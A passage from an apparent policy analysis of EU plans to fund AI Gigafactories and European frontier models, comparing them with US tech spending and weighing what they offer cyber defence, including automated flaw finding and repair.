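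The money is much less certain than the chip counts. El Derecho puts the EU's maximum contribution at €500 million for each medium-sized site and €1 billion for each large one, which adds up to €5 billion. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that eighteen of them have pledged about €3 billion in total and nine have pledged nothing. Those pledges more than match the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed, but they would fall about €2 billion short if all seven sites received the maximum. The rest of the EU's share depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which politicians have yet to agree on.

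Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that unnamed potential bidders complain that public money pays only for the chips, not for buildings, grid connections, staff or electricity. They also say that few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimate that 30% of demand is for training and 70% for running models, while the tender requires an even split. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists Deutsche Telekom among the companies wary of the economics. These companies may be bargaining for better terms. Few companies anywhere train large models, but one serious European developer could fill half a site by itself.

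The deadline for bids is now 30 December 2026 for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. The medium-sized sites must start operating within 18 months of signing, according to Agence Europe, and at first they need only 25,000 chips. If the parties sign in June 2027, the first phase could open as late as December 2028. Snabe says Europe has 12 to 18 months, until May 2028 at the latest, to speed up and set its course in industrial AI, so it would have to make its main choices before it has the computers.

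The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund is further off. TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund* reports that the Commission wants it to operate from the start of the 2028 budget, and that Henna Virkkunen hopes for total investment of €400 to €500 billion. To reach that total, each euro in the fund would have to attract seven to nine from elsewhere. Investors already hesitate over the Gigafactory plan, which assumes only two private euros for each public one. At that ratio, a €50 billion fund would lead to €150 billion of total investment. The fund would also have to cover quantum computing and other technologies, and the law behind it still needs approval from the Parliament and member states.

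### How this compares with American spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is €625 billion, or €1.7 billion a day, at The National's exchange rate from June (€200 billion to $232 billion).

The sums in the table total €87 billion (2 + 5 + 30 + 50), including the private share of the Gigafactories. The four American companies would spend that in 51 days. Spread over the seven years of the next EU budget, it is €12.4 billion a year, or 2% of the companies' annual spending. If one counts only the firm €1 billion from the EU and the €3 billion that states have pledged to the Gigafactories, the total is €4 billion, which the four companies would spend in less than two and a half days.

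The comparison is rough because the American figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of the European total would go to companies that do not build AI models. European companies also invest outside these programmes. The Commission estimates that expanding data centres and carrying out its cloud and AI plans will take €300 billion by 2036, mostly private money. That is about €30 billion a year, or 5% of what the four companies planned for 2026. Europe cannot match their spending under these plans, so a European developer would have to follow the leaders at lower cost or specialise.

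### Where European models stand

The blueprint counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe (including the United Kingdom). This count shows how many developers are active near the frontier, but it is a poor measure of how good Europe's best model is. China had far fewer notable models than the United States, yet open-weight models from Chinese developers trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

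France's Mistral AI is the European developer to watch. A general ranking of its Mistral Large 4 would be of limited use to a hospital or a national CSIRT, because it mixes the few skills that matter for security with others such as writing and mathematics. ENISA's security tests of Mistral's models are more relevant. To help buyers, ENISA should report false alarms and failed fixes as well as successes, and include GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 for comparison. If Mistral's model came close to GLM-5.3, a CSIRT would lose little by replacing a Chinese fallback with a European one. If it fell far short, European hosting would not make up for the security flaws the model missed.

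The EUROPA consortium is the other main candidate. It won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge and receives time on Europe's public supercomputers. Its model will be open source, so operators could keep their copies through any export ban. That protection has become more valuable since the autumn. Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* reports that Ursula von der Leyen cited the American restrictions of June and a Chinese proposal in October for export controls. If China adopted such controls, Europe might not get the next Chinese models.

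Criminals could download the European model too. If it posed a systemic risk, the Commission would have to supervise a model that it helped to create. The Commission should let evaluators with no stake in the project test the model before publication. The consortium could also remove the ability to write advanced exploits from the public version and offer it only to vetted defenders, although others could restore some of that ability through further training.

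### What cyber defence needs

Snabe prefers specialised industrial models to a costly race for the frontier. Whether that works for cyber defence depends on the task.

Weaker models can find and fix many software flaws when combined with the right tools. In August 2025, before Mythos, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional security software. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open source programs and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. However, the flaws were in open source code with working tests, and many hospital devices have neither.

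A weaker model can partly make up for its lower success rate by trying more often. Suppose a frontier model finds a certain flaw in 20% of attempts, at €15 each. It needs 14 attempts, costing €210, for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at €6 each needs 29, costing €174. At the same €6 price, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts needs 59, costing €354. More attempts do not help a model that cannot find the flaw at all. A cheaper model is therefore a reasonable choice if it succeeds about half as often as the best, but not if it is far behind.

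The last case is the dangerous one when a manufacturer is searching for flaws. If an attacker's frontier model can find 100 flaws in Velmar's routers and Velmar's own model can find only 80 of them, the attacker can still exploit the other 20. Manufacturers therefore need the best model they can get for this task.

Repair is different because the flaw is already known. The model has to understand the surrounding code, write a change that fixes the flaw, and check that the product still works. Good tests and knowledge of the product can matter more than the model's general ability. The same is true of sorting alerts in a hospital's network. There, a model on European servers can also process patient data that the hospital should not send to California.

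Specialising is also much cheaper. If a chip costs €2 an hour, adapting an existing model with 1,000 chips for 30 days takes 720,000 chip-hours and costs €1.44 million. A training run on 100,000 chips for 90 days takes 216 million chip-hours and costs €432 million, 300 times as much, before salaries, data and failed attempts.

Someone still has to supply the model that Europeans adapt. The best argument for EUROPA and Mistral, even if neither reaches the frontier, is that a European base model a few months behind would support dozens of specialised ones. The specialised models would need protection too, because a repair system often has to prove that a fix works by producing an attack that succeeds before the fix and fails after it. Criminals could use that attack against systems that haven't been fixed.

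### The Grand Challenge on repairs

The Commission scheduled its Grand Challenge on AI-assisted repair for the last quarter of 2026. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, which manages EU funding for security research, will support it, and ENISA will cooperate. They want security companies, researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and open source developers to build one system that helps security teams with every step from analysing a flaw to installing the fix. Participants would test promising versions in realistic conditions before organisations across Europe could use them.

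The Action Plan does not specify a prize or budget for the challenge, but it mentions €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity under two EU programmes by the end of the current budget period. Three research projects were due to start at the end of 2026, on tasks such as detecting attacks, responding to them and repairing systems automatically. The Commission also wants to open the AI Factories to teams that test, train or run models for cyber defence.

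This is probably the best value of all the programmes, because it addresses the step where defenders fall behind and does not require Europe to outspend anyone. Its success will depend on what the organisers measure, because if they count patches written, teams will produce many that nobody dares to install. A better measure is how many hospital devices run a correct fix a week after a flaw is discovered, and how many stopped working because of the fix. To measure that, the organisers need manufacturers and hospitals in the contest from the start.

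### Whether not building costs more

The Commission bases its case for a full frontier model on more than cybersecurity. It argues that building one may be very expensive, but that the cost of not building "may be even larger and grow every year". It does not quantify either cost.

If a European programme cost €30 billion a year more than it earned, and the annual chance of losing foreign frontier models for a long period were 5%, the programme would pay for itself only if such a loss would cause at least €600 billion of damage (30 ÷ 0.05), roughly 3% of the EU's annual economic output. This assumes that a European model would prevent all of the damage. If open-weight models already prevented two thirds of it, the European model could prevent only the remaining third, and the total damage would have to be at least €1.8 trillion. At a 20% annual risk, the two thresholds would fall to €150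 billion and €450 billion.

Nobody knows the real probability. The June ban was short and affected only one company's models, which suggests the damage so far has been limited. But hospitals and power companies will rely on AI more in 2030 than they do now, so the same ban would do more harm then. The programme would also bring benefits that the calculation leaves out, such as profits that stay in Europe and a stronger position in negotiations with Washington.

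The claim that the cost grows every year is less convincing. Waiting lets the gap in experience and infrastructure widen, but it can also save money, because followers learn from published research and reach last year's capabilities for less than the leaders spent. This favours keeping the ability to build a frontier model over paying now to lead.

The Commission has not shown that cyber defence alone justifies spending hundreds of billions on a full frontier model. The cheaper course is to pay now for the repair system, a European base model and at least one Gigafactory with firm funding. In 2028, when the first site may be running and the new EU budget begins, ENISA's tests should show how many dangerous flaws the European models still miss. If they miss many and access to American models remains uncertain, the case for the larger investment will be much stronger.
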